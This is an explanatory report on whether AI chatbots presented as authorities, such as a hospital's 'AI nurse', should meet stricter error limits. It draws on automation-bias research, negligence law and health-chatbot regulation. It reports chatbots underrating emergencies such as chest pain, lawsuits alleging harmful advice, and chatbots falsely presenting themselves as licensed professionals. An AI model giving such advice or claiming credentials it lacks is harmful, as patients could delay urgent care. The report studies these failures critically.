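# Should AI Systems Presented as Authorities Meet a Stricter Safety Standard?

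## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to what a user types. The companies that train them often sell access to them, and the buyers offer the models to the public under their own names and with their own claims. The same model can therefore be presented as a general assistant that may get things wrong or as an expert adviser backed by a hospital, a firm or a government department. People who write safety rules have to decide whether a model presented as an expert should meet a stricter limit on false and harmful answers.

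Suppose a company releases the same model in two products. One is a general chatbot with a notice that it can make mistakes. The other is in a hospital's patient portal, the website where patients read their test results and write to their doctors, and the hospital calls it an "AI nurse". A 58-year-old man who is having a heart attack types the same description of his tight chest into both. Both reply that he probably has a strained muscle and should rest and see how it feels tomorrow. That answer is unacceptable in either product, but every model makes some errors, so someone has to decide how many such answers are too many. Should that number be lower for the AI nurse?

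Real products have come close to this. In April 2026 Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, began rolling out a portal assistant that helps patients draft messages to staff but gives no medical advice. It runs on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the hospital adds its own triage protocols, the rules staff use to sort patients by urgency. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut has gone further with PatientGPT, a chatbot from the company K Health that answers medical questions and asks patients about their symptoms. Hartford is on track to invite more than a million adults to try it by the end of 2026, according to HealthTech (2026). OpenAI has also announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT itself to patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

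The bad answer is realistic too. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, missed high-risk emergencies. PatientGPT failed in 8.5 percent of high-risk scenarios when testers set out to provoke failures, and in some of those failures it underrated urgent symptoms. These results are not enough to rank the two products, and the Hartford study did not specify which scenarios it counted as high-risk.

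Hospital chatbots also differ from consumer ones in how they work. PatientGPT draws on the patient's records, follows clinical flowcharts once someone describes symptoms, and refuses further questions after directing a patient to urgent or emergency care. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that a chatbot with a route to local care is "structurally safer" than one without. The chest pain example leaves out these differences so that only the presentation varies. With real products, one has to separate what the system does from what its owner claims for it, which is often hard.

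Deployment framing is everything about a product that signals to users what it is and how far to rely on it, including its name, advertising, persona, setting and interface. An authority claim is a statement or design choice that presents the system as expert, well tested or officially backed. Perceived authority is the degree to which users take the system for a qualified source whose answers need no checking. Authority claims and perceived authority can occur separately, since patients can ignore a hospital's authority claim or trust a plain chatbot without checking its answers, even when nothing encourages them to.

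The question matters because presenting a system as an authority may change its uptake rate, the share of its answers that users adopt. In an invented example, a general chatbot and an AI nurse each wrongly tell 20 of every 1,000 people having a heart attack to stay at home. If half of the chatbot's users and nine in ten of the nurse's users follow that advice, 10 people stay at home because of the chatbot and 18 because of the nurse. The nurse's error rate would have to fall to about 11 in 1,000 for the two to cause equal harm. But people who follow more of the wrong answers may also follow more of the right ones, so uptake should be measured separately for right and wrong answers. The harm also depends on users' unaided accuracy, which is how often they would be right without the system, since a man who would have stayed at home anyway loses less from a bad answer than one who was about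 to go to hospital.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The terms used here come from aircraft cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, so the scheme already allowed for fault by whoever installs a system.

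In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See asked what makes reliance appropriate. Their examples include both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, so a patient relies on the AI nurse when he acts on its answer, whether or not he trusts it.

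Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. The man who stays on the sofa over-relies. If the system had correctly urged him to call an ambulance and he had dismissed the advice as exaggerated, he would have under-relied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, a patient who follows every answer from a very accurate system does well but does not rely on it appropriately, because he complies without judging whether each answer is correct.

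Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong causes for people's errors with computer aids, and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that miss some of the real causes. The word is safest when it means only that the output was wrong and the user accepted it, without implying why.

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They use "functional specificity" to describe whether a person's trust varies with a system's separate abilities or is the same for all of them. A patient who has found the portal's AI nurse good at explaining cholesterol results may trust it equally on chest pain, where it could be much worse. A job title like "nurse" makes this more likely because it covers everything a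 nurse can do.

People's trust in a product often doesn't match their reliance on it, so asking whether they trust it is easy but not a dependable way to measure reliance. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as circumstances allow. Someone may trust a system and have no time to use it. A person with doubts about the AI nurse may still follow it at two in the morning because no human is answering the phone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the other influences on reliance. Some of the literature still blurs the distinction. For example, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, treat proper trust calibration and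 appropriate reliance as the same thing.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it. The man who rests because the portal told him to has made this kind of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The man would have made this kind of error if he had asked only about heartburn tablets, mentioned his tight chest in passing, and taken the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

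Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors and shows that trust and reliance can differ. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. On another six events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Yet these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its directives were correct about 82 percent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 percent.

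So these students underrated the system and still made errors by following it, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. The aid did help them overall, as they got more events right than the unaided group (88.67 against 83.68). The participants were undergraduates using a simulator, not patients in pain, which limits how far the numbers generalize. The point about measurement applies more widely. A survey finding that patients are wary of the AI nurse would be weak evidence that they will disregard its mistaken advice.

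### Where perceived authority comes from

At least three kinds of claim can produce "authority", and they can occur separately, but much of the argument over stricter standards treats authority as one thing.

Claimed expertise is the professional title given to an AI system, such as "nurse" in "AI nurse". Lee and See cite the observation that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role, whatever the individual's abilities. A chatbot with a professional title benefits from that kind of trust, although the model has no nursing education and no licensing board can bar it from practice. A persona or a clinical manner might have some of the same effect without the title.

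A maker can also cite testing. Ran Shaul, a founder of K Health, told Palmer "We think we passed the test" after a pilot of 400 PatientGPT conversations had shown no apparent safety issues. Such a claim, if true, warrants some extra trust, but it can still prove less than a patient would assume. Several AI researchers questioned whether 400 conversations were enough.

An AI system can also gain authority from the institution that deploys it. Atlantic Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, launched PatientGPT under the hospital's name, promising "trusted, personalized health guidance", though it also said that the tool does not replace a physician's care. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) presents Hartford's version as a safe option for patients who choose to consult AI, while noting that the pilot had run to nearly 400 conversations.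 Even without such promises, a chatbot that appears beside a patient's blood results, behind the hospital's login page, looks like part of the hospital. Staff are exposed to this influence too. Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative can foster over-reliance by signalling that nobody needs to check.

A start-up with no hospital behind it can call its product an AI doctor, and a hospital can put its name on a tool that claims no expertise, as Vanderbilt roughly does. An AI nurse with a published accuracy figure in a hospital portal has all three sources. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several bases tends to be robust, while trust that rests on one can be fragile. If that holds for chatbots, patients might keep trusting such a system after errors that would have made them distrust a plain one. Separating the three sources also matters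 for policy, since a ban on professional titles would not remove the hospital's logo.

### Four things called a standard

In this report, a safety standard is a limit that a developer, regulator or court sets on false or harmful outputs. People use "standard" for at least four instruments, one of which does not limit wrong advice.

A release threshold is the level of performance that a developer, or a hospital that buys from one, demands before letting the public use a system. It limits outputs directly. Cheney reported for the trade publication HealthLeaders that Hartford reviewed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety before the wider rollout. Such a review becomes a threshold only when someone states a number that the system must meet, and small samples can't support a strict one. Suppose that none of the 400 pilot conversations contained a failure and that they were a fair sample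 of later use. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, because the usual 95 percent upper bound after no failures in n trials is roughly 3/n. If a million patients each had one conversation, that rate would mean 7,500 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 400 conversations are too few to show that.

A regulatory class is the category product law assigns to a system, such as ordinary software or medical device. Higher-risk classes bring heavier duties, such as providing evidence of performance or getting approval before sale, so a class limits outputs indirectly, through what the maker has to prove. A product's intended purpose is the use its maker states in the labelling, instructions and promotion. Some laws already use this purpose to decide which duties apply, so a maker's claims can affect its duties.

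The standard of care in a negligence case is the conduct legally expected of a reasonably careful person or organisation in the defendant's position. It has no fixed error rate, and a single wrong answer does not by itself prove negligence. Courts act after the fact, but the prospect of paying damages gives a hospital reason to prevent harmful outputs. Nadkarni told Palmer that a health system that puts its brand on a chatbot runs much higher risks than a commercial chatbot company, and doubted that the "regulatory haze" around consumer products would extend to the health system.

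Advertising rules limit claims. One example is California's AB 489, which the governor approved in October 2025. The law firm Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) explains that the law bars developers and deployers from using terms that falsely suggest a licensed professional is operating an AI system. The ban covers the system's functionality as well as its advertising, so it would apply to a chatbot that introduced itself as a registered nurse, though not to the advice about the strained muscle. The Oregon Legislature (2025) considered a narrower bill that would bar AI agents from using certain nursing titles. An earlier version covered the word "nurse" and similar titles generally, but the amended text lists specific titles, beginning with Advanced Practice Registered Nurse.

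Under the disputed proposal, an AI system's claim of authority would trigger a limit on how often the system may be wrong. This combines a rule on titles with a strict release threshold. A hospital could comply with a rule on titles alone by renaming its AI nurse "portal assistant", without changing the answer it gives a patient with chest pain. If there were only a strict release threshold, the hospital could keep the name but would have to fix the answer.

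## The case for a stricter standard where a system claims authority

There are four arguments for setting a lower error limit for the AI nurse than for the plain chatbot. They draw mostly on the law on bad advice given by people. Scholars who extend that law to AI usually ask whether a company owes its users a duty of care, and rarely ask how many wrong answers are too many, so supporters of a stricter limit have to make part of the case themselves.

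### Inviting people to rely

An adviser can be liable for careless statements even to someone who never hired him. The leading English case is Hedley Byrne v Heller, decided in 1963 by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was placing orders for a client called Easipower and would have to pay for them if Easipower couldn't. According to Doyles Arbitration Lawyers' *Hedley Byrne & Co v Heller & Partners*, the agency had its bankers ask Heller, Easipower's bank, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable reference but said it was "without responsibility". The agency went ahead, lost a lot of money and sued.

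Heller won because of that disclaimer, but the judges also laid down a principle for advisers who give none. *Mind Your Words*, a note on the case by the law firm Skrine, quotes Lord Morris as saying that someone with a special skill who undertakes to use it to help another person owes that person a duty of care if they rely on the skill. The duty applies even if there is no contract and the help consists only of words.

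The American counterpart is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. It covers people who supply false information to guide others in business, either in the course of their own work or in a deal in which they have a financial interest. If they don't take reasonable care, they are liable for the money others lose by justifiably relying on that information. The Iowa Supreme Court's ruling in *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (text on FindLaw) shows how broadly the rule can apply. A guidance counsellor told a high school basketball player that a course would count towards his eligibility for college sport. It didn't, and he lost a five-year scholarship. The court let his case go ahead and compared it to clients' claims against professionals whose expertise they had sought.

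Applied to the AI nurse, the argument runs:

1. A hospital that calls its chatbot a nurse leads patients to think it wants them to rely on the answers (empirical).
2. Whoever invites others to rely owes them care in what follows (moral).
3. A company that offers a plain chatbot with a notice about mistakes makes a weaker invitation, or none (empirical).
4. So the hospital owes its patients more care than the company owes its users, and should tolerate fewer wrong answers.

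The legal theorist Stephen Perry bases his defence of the moral premise on autonomy. He argues that if I invite you to rely on me and you are harmed as a result, I have interfered with your choice. Gergen (2006), in *The Ambit of Negligence Liability for Pure Economic Loss*, explains Perry's test with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily walks in Königsberg were so regular that a neighbour could set his watch by them. Kant may skip a walk even if he knows the neighbour does this. He would owe the neighbour care only if he had told the neighbour he could rely on the walks.

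That test applies when someone loses only money, and the law requires less when someone may get hurt. Gergen imagines a father who stands at a street corner every morning to see his own child across. Other parents notice and start letting their children walk to school alone. He never invited them to rely on him, but once he knows they do, he must tell them before he stops coming.

A man with chest pain is more like those children than like Kant's neighbour. If the company behind the plain chatbot knows that people ask it about chest pain and act on the answers, it may owe him care too, even if it never invited him to rely on it. This weakens the argument in the case where supporters most want it to work. They can still say that the hospital's invitation makes his reliance more reasonable and raises the level of care he can expect.

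English legal opinion gives some support to a stricter standard. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a business could be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf. Someone who only passes on output labelled as AI-generated, and has no belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* describes an earlier draft in which presentation affected both whether the user's reliance was reasonable and how much care the law required. Still, the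 taskforce focuses on carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than on the wrong output itself.

Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* comes closer to a specific standard. Wong suggests that a provider that markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" has arguably taken on a duty to provide information and advice at the level of a human secretary. By the same reasoning, a hospital that calls its chatbot a "nurse" has taken on a duty to advise at the level of a nurse. The hospital also could not count on a line in its terms of use to protect it, as one protected Heller. Wong points out that if a person gave detailed medical advice for a fee, it would be odd for a general disclaimer to eliminate her duty.

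### Losing the user's own checks

A wrong answer does no harm if somebody catches it. Suppose the man shows the reply to his wife, who once took a first-aid course. If it came from a plain chatbot, she might tell him to call an ambulance anyway. If it came from the hospital's nurse, she might think that the hospital knows better than she does. The argument from such cases has more steps than the one about invitations, and nearly all of them are factual:

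1. People check an answer less when its source claims expertise (empirical).
2. Some of the checks they skip would have caught wrong answers (empirical).
3. So, at the same error rate, the product that claims expertise does more harm.
4. A company should not expose people to extra harm through the way it presents a product (moral).
5. So it should make up for the lost checks with fewer errors.

If claims of expertise barely change how people check answers, the argument gives no reason to treat the two products differently. The moral premise is also more debatable than it looks. If patients follow more of the nurse's right answers as well as more of the wrong ones, a supporter has to explain why the extra harm should count without being weighed against the benefit.

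A hospital could reply that a patient who doesn't check is solely to blame. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) examine when this blame is fair and divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence against it. They consider this negligent and hold the person accountable for it in high-stakes work. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway, treating it as the higher authority.

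Their example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Switching improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38.

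Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong bias because it interferes with people's autonomy, since they stop treating themselves as entitled to decide. It also defeats the purpose of putting a human in charge of a grave decision, which is to have someone weigh the particular case. In their view, a system's usual accuracy is a reason to trust it in general but isn't enough to justify a decision against evidence that the system was wrong this time, so the operator must answer for that decision. They don't hold the operator solely responsible, because overtrust also comes from a system's reputation and from institutions that discourage disagreement, for instance by demanding a long justification whenever staff depart from a recommendation.

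Their operators are people like radiologists and loan officers, whose jobs carry duties. In their account, contrary evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it with reasonable effort. A patient at home has no such role and often can't tell a strained muscle from a heart attack, so by their definitions he may not be showing automation bias. They also accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at something people can't verify.

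The reply that the user should have checked is therefore fairly strong when the user is a member of the hospital's staff, but weak when he is a patient. If the patient isn't at fault, the obvious candidates are the people who built the system and those who presented it to him as a nurse. Jovchevski and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Their proposed remedies are features that make users think again, and they don't discuss a lower error limit.

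### Choosing the label and gaining from it

The hospital chose to call its software a "nurse", and it gains from the trust that name attracts. It could have called the same software a symptom checker and accepted less interest from patients. The argument's moral premise is that whoever creates a risk to others for their own benefit should pay to keep that risk small. The hospital should therefore pay for the lower error rate or choose a name that claims less authority.

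*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) makes a legal argument for a stricter standard. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must put another person's interests first because that person has placed trust in them. Marks argues that companies that market AI systems as advisers or therapists cultivate the same kind of trust, so they should owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality, and standard terms of service should not cancel these duties. In Marks's view, letting companies "cultivate fiduciary-level trust while disclaiming fiduciary-level responsibility" would reward the opportunism that fiduciary law exists to stop.

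Marks puts responsibility on the deployer, the company that places the system before the user. Sharma (2025) instead blames the engineers who build AI systems, saying they either don't know how to build better ones or are told not to by companies that pursue profit. The difference matters for the AI nurse because one company trained the model and the hospital picked the name, so an argument about choosing the label applies only to the hospital. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports a similar division in English law, where developers of task-specific applications may often owe duties, while makers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when a later use turns out to be unforeseeable or badly tested. The hospital can't retrain the model, but it can buy a different one, add its own protocols or limit what the nurse will answer.

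The appeal to profit is the weaker half of this argument, though courts give it some weight. In the Iowa case, the judges treated a financial interest in supplying information as an additional ground for a duty, and said that information given free, or as a sideline to another service, creates no duty. A hospital could argue that its chatbot is both free and a sideline, but those limits come from cases about lost money and fit injured patients poorly. It would also be strange to let a public health service's AI nurse miss more heart attacks than a commercial hospital's because the service earned nothing from it. I think the provider's voluntary choice of the label is the better ground, and it applies to both public and commercial providers.

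### Professionals and friends

If a friend wrongly says over dinner that your chest pain is probably a pulled muscle, they have made a mistake, but a nurse who makes the same mistake at work may have been negligent. The judges in Hedley Byrne made this distinction. One of them said, in a passage Skrine quotes, that no duty arises from "a casual social approach" and that the inquiry must normally concern a business or professional matter whose gravity is clear.

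The law professor Claudia Haupt has done much of the work of carrying this distinction over to AI. Professional advice is valuable, writes Haupt, in *Artificial Professional Advice*, because professionals have knowledge that their clients lack. That gap also leaves clients badly placed to judge what they are told, which is why the law regulates the adviser. With her reasoning as its base, the argument is:

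1. Professionals should meet a higher standard than friends, because their clients act on advice they can't judge (moral).
2. Patients can't judge an AI nurse's advice any better than a human nurse's (empirical).
3. Patients use the AI nurse for questions they would otherwise take to a professional (empirical).
4. So its advice should meet a professional's standard.

In an abstract included in barnoldlaw's *AI Professional Advising* (2020), Haupt describes the rules for professionals as a way to ensure that clients get reliable, comprehensive and accurate advice, and notes that no such rules exist for advice given by AI. She proposes starting with the existing rules for advice-giving professions instead of assessing each algorithm separately. But in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Tobey found that US courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional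 standards of doctors and lawyers.

Jane Bambauer, another law professor, supports a stricter standard with more reservations. In a 2023 essay on negligent AI speech, she considers which existing relationship a chatbot and its user most resemble. According to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Bambauer thinks developers should not be liable where the output resembles a book, and cites a case about a guide that identified poisonous mushrooms as edible. Where the output resembles specialised medical or legal advice, a higher duty might apply. She also considers a comparison with a precocious child who wanders off, whose parents may be liable for poor supervision.

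This gives supporters the contrast they want between the two products, but it starts from a low standard. *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, quotes her advice that courts should first presume that AI output is like Google search results or mass media. Her introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, warns that existing duty rules could turn out too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogy a court picks.

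Many products also fall between friend and professional. In *Gray Advice*, Porcaro (2024) uses the title term for digital products that blur self-help and professional advice. A hospital chatbot that discusses symptoms but says it does not replace a doctor fits this description. Marks accepts that "a doctor bot is not a doctor" and that users may reasonably expect something different from it. The duty of care Marks proposes would depend on what the system was built to do and what it can actually do, so the standard may be lower than a nurse's.

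### A rule about claims or a rule about reliance

These arguments support two rules. A claim-triggered rule applies the stricter limit to any product whose owner presents it as an authority, whether or not patients believe the claim. A reliance-triggered rule applies the limit to any product whose answers people accept without checking, whatever the owner says about it.

Judges have split over a similar choice. In Mutual Life v Evatt, an Australian case appealed to the Privy Council in London, a man sued an insurance company over investment advice. According to vLex's *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, the majority held that the company owed him only an honest answer, because giving such advice was not its business and it had not claimed the skill to do so. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, who had both been judges in Hedley Byrne, dissented. They thought the company owed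 him more than honesty because he had gone to a business for considered advice and made clear that he would act on it.

A chatbot that claims no medical authority would escape the claim-triggered rule even if millions of people used it as a doctor. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, objects to this in a passage quoted in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*. She wants an early answer on what the law requires of chatbots that people already treat as health advisers, although their makers disclaim that role. A reliance-triggered rule would cover these chatbots, but reliance is hard to measure before release, and a company could face a stricter limit because of trust it had tried to discourage. The claim-triggered rule is easier to apply because a regulator can read the advertising before launch, but a company can also evade it more easily by rewriting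 that advertising.

Both rules are harder to apply when a chatbot makes claims about itself in conversation. For example, a hospital might advertise a "portal assistant" that then tells patients it is a nurse. Marks would count the chatbot's claim and hold the deployer responsible for the resulting trust. Wong is more cautious because users can manipulate chatbots into producing surprising statements. Wong expects courts to consider the purpose of each representation.

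The arguments about inviting reliance and choosing the label favour a claim-triggered rule, since both depend on something the hospital did. The argument about lost checks favours a reliance-triggered one. Someone who accepts only that argument would object to the word "nurse" only if it changes what patients do. Haupt's argument depends on the role the system plays in a patient's life, which its owner's claims may or may not describe accurately.

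### What if the claim is true?

If the hospital is right that its AI nurse advises as well as a good human nurse, calling it a nurse misleads nobody, and patients who follow its advice do well. A stricter limit would then seem to penalize the hospital for advertising honestly.

Supporters reply that a system as good as its advertising already meets the stricter limit, so the rule burdens only systems that fall short. Contracts can already work this way. HSF Kramer notes that a developer who warrants a certain accuracy is in breach if the system doesn't reach it, however careful the developer was.

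The reply is sound if the limit depends on what the hospital claims, but it can fail if the limit depends on how much people rely on the system. Suppose good human nurses miss 15 of every 1,000 heart attacks and the AI nurse also misses 15, so its title is accurate. In the earlier invented example, the AI nurse could miss only about 11 in 1,000 if it was to do no more harm than the plain chatbot, so this one would fail. A supporter therefore has to decide whether the AI nurse must be as good as the hospital says or good enough to offset the trust it attracts. A truthful hospital can always meet the first demand, but not always the second.

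Even a hospital that meets the stricter standard has to prove it, and testing costs money. Supporters can fairly answer that the hospital should have done the testing before it made the claim. Vague praise such as "trusted guidance" is harder to deal with, because no error rate would make it false. A court could treat the phrase as Wong treats "intelligent assistant", and ask what service it would lead a patient to expect from a person.

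## The case against tying the standard to presentation

Some people who reject a special limit for the AI nurse want the plain chatbot to meet the same limit. Others would regulate what the hospital claims about its software, but not the software's error rate. Still others would let patients decide whose advice to take. These positions conflict, and an argument against one often supports another.

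### Follow the use, whatever the label

*Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT, a general chatbot, about health and wellness. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a Florida man, which alleges that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, because ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from getting treatment. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, has also sued. These are allegations, but they show that people will consult a chatbot about serious illness even when nobody has presented it as a nurse.

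The argument is that OpenAI can foresee a question about chest pain as easily as the hospital can, and that a wrong answer from either is equally dangerous. The limit should therefore depend on what people predictably do with a product and how badly that can hurt them.

General chatbots also have far more users, which strengthens the argument. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a chatbot about their health in a given week is having a heart attack. For ChatGPT, that would be 23,000 people. At the invented rates used earlier (20 wrong answers per 1,000, half of them followed), 230 of them would stay at home. If an AI nurse had a million users a week and the same error rate, about two would stay at home, even if nine in ten patients followed its wrong answers. The general chatbot would do over a hundred times as much damage even though the nurse is nearly twice as dangerous to each user, so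 a regulator with a small staff would reasonably start with the chatbot.

A rule based on claims may also reward developers for labelling a dangerous product modestly. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) point out that under European law a wooden popsicle stick is a food accessory, while an identical stick intended for holding down a patient's tongue is a medical device. By the same reasoning, they say, a chatbot for stroke survivors probably counts as a device if a hospital introduces it at discharge as part of follow-up care, even if it gives only general information. A functionally identical chatbot in an app store may not count if it makes no claims about a disease. They note that staying outside the device rules saves money and time.

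General chatbots benefit most from this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) concludes that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to prove that OpenAI intends ChatGPT for medical purposes, and notes that such products often carry disclaimers telling users to consult a real doctor. According to Chua and colleagues, OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice and cap its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. But when researchers put mental health questions to 41 models for *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), only 11 percent of the responses said that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations, though 85 percent recommended a professional.

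A maker's stated purpose might not control what a model does. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to follow the US drug and device regulator's guidance. Both still readily gave the kind of decision support that the guidance reserves for authorised devices.

A product that makes bold claims can be in a worse legal position than a modest one built on the same model. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a Hong Kong company's app with an estimated five million downloads, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to run an "AI Doctor" with five specialist personas. A tester told the cardiologist persona about chest pain that got worse on the stairs. It mentioned a possible heart problem but recommended rest and an appointment with a cardiologist, when it should have told the user to get immediate medical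 attention. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) report the test in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* and argue that the app's claimed medical purpose makes it a medical device, though no regulator had approved it as one. If the company had sold the app as a general chatbot, the advice could have been just as bad, but the legal case against it would have been weaker.

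#### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a duty for makers of both general and specialised models to minimise "careless speech". An answer is careless speech if it responds to a factual question, seems authoritative, objective or factually correct to users, and has at least one of several defects. These defects include invented facts, missing context and a failure to signal uncertainty.

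That definition includes how the answer is presented, not how the product is presented, so a plain chatbot that replies in a confident tone meets it as easily as an AI nurse does. Wachter and colleagues also show why a product's label may be a poor guide. Microsoft likened using its Bing chatbot to having a "research assistant" at your side, but warned elsewhere that Bing would sometimes misrepresent the information it found.

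Wachter and colleagues' most promising precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued because Google suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. He lost twice before the Federal Court of Justice ruled for him. The judges reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with what they typed, even though the suggestions reflected other people's searches and Google had not designed the feature to state facts. Wachter and colleagues think a court could reason the same way about a chatbot's answers.

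The proposal fits the man with chest pain less well. Wachter and colleagues are concerned with slow damage to science, education and shared knowledge, and they set aside acute harm to individuals because other laws already deal with it. The German court required Google to act only once it knew about a false suggestion, which would be too late for him. The duty Wachter and colleagues propose also sets no limit on errors. It would require makers to draw on varied sources, align their models with the truth, and report openly on how they do so.

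*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives a reason to be wary of a numerical limit: accuracy usually means agreement with a chosen dataset, which is not the same as truth. This problem is serious for questions about history or politics but smaller for diagnosing heart attacks, because doctors can usually establish whether the patient had one.

#### Why the label may still matter

Supporters of a stricter limit for the AI nurse can answer the point about modest labels by defining a claim broadly. Marsfeldt and colleagues say that regulators look mainly at what a chatbot is meant to do, so an "AI doctor" that only explains general facts may fall outside the device rules, while a modestly named chatbot that interprets symptoms may not. A hospital could not avoid such a rule just by renaming its nurse. This is their interpretation of the law, though, and they warn that regulators may differ.

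This answer doesn't cover ChatGPT, which people use for medical advice whether or not its maker designed it for that. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* replies that doctors and patients have long used drugs and devices for purposes the makers never stated, and that regulators handle this without giving up the idea of intended use. The comparison is weaker for someone using ChatGPT alone at home, because a doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use has the training to weigh the risk.

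Chua and colleagues would still tie the standard to what developers claim, but would change the incentive. Developers would start with low-risk pilots and take on more serious tasks as the evidence improved. In return for oversight and shared liability, they would gain access to patient records and public funding, which a company could lose by choosing a modest label. The proposal would also give national health assistants a central role. One of its authors runs Australia's Healthdirect service, and the other two co-founded an AI governance advisory firm.

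If calling a chatbot a nurse makes patients follow more of its wrong answers, that extra harm is foreseeable too, so anyone who wants the limit to follow foreseeable harm has to count the label. A regulator could set one limit for every chatbot that people predictably use for medical advice and a lower one for those whose presentation adds to the danger. The argument from foreseeable use is therefore a strong reason not to make presentation the only trigger, but a weak reason to ignore it.

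### Police the claim and leave the answers alone

People who would rather regulate claims have objected to a New York bill, S7263, that would let people sue the owner of a chatbot that gives a "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the sponsors want professional advice to come only from licensed humans. Workplace Privacy Report notes that a disclaimer alone would not be a defence. A state senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in early 2026, according to StateScoop.

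Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor who also runs an AI company, criticises New York's bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The bill's stated target is impersonation, but a chatbot's owner could be liable even if the chatbot never claims a licence and makes clear that it is software. The bill also does not define "substantive". Roberts would replace it with a narrow law against false representation, which would bar chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed, falsely saying that a human professional had reviewed an answer, or using protected titles in ways likely to mislead.

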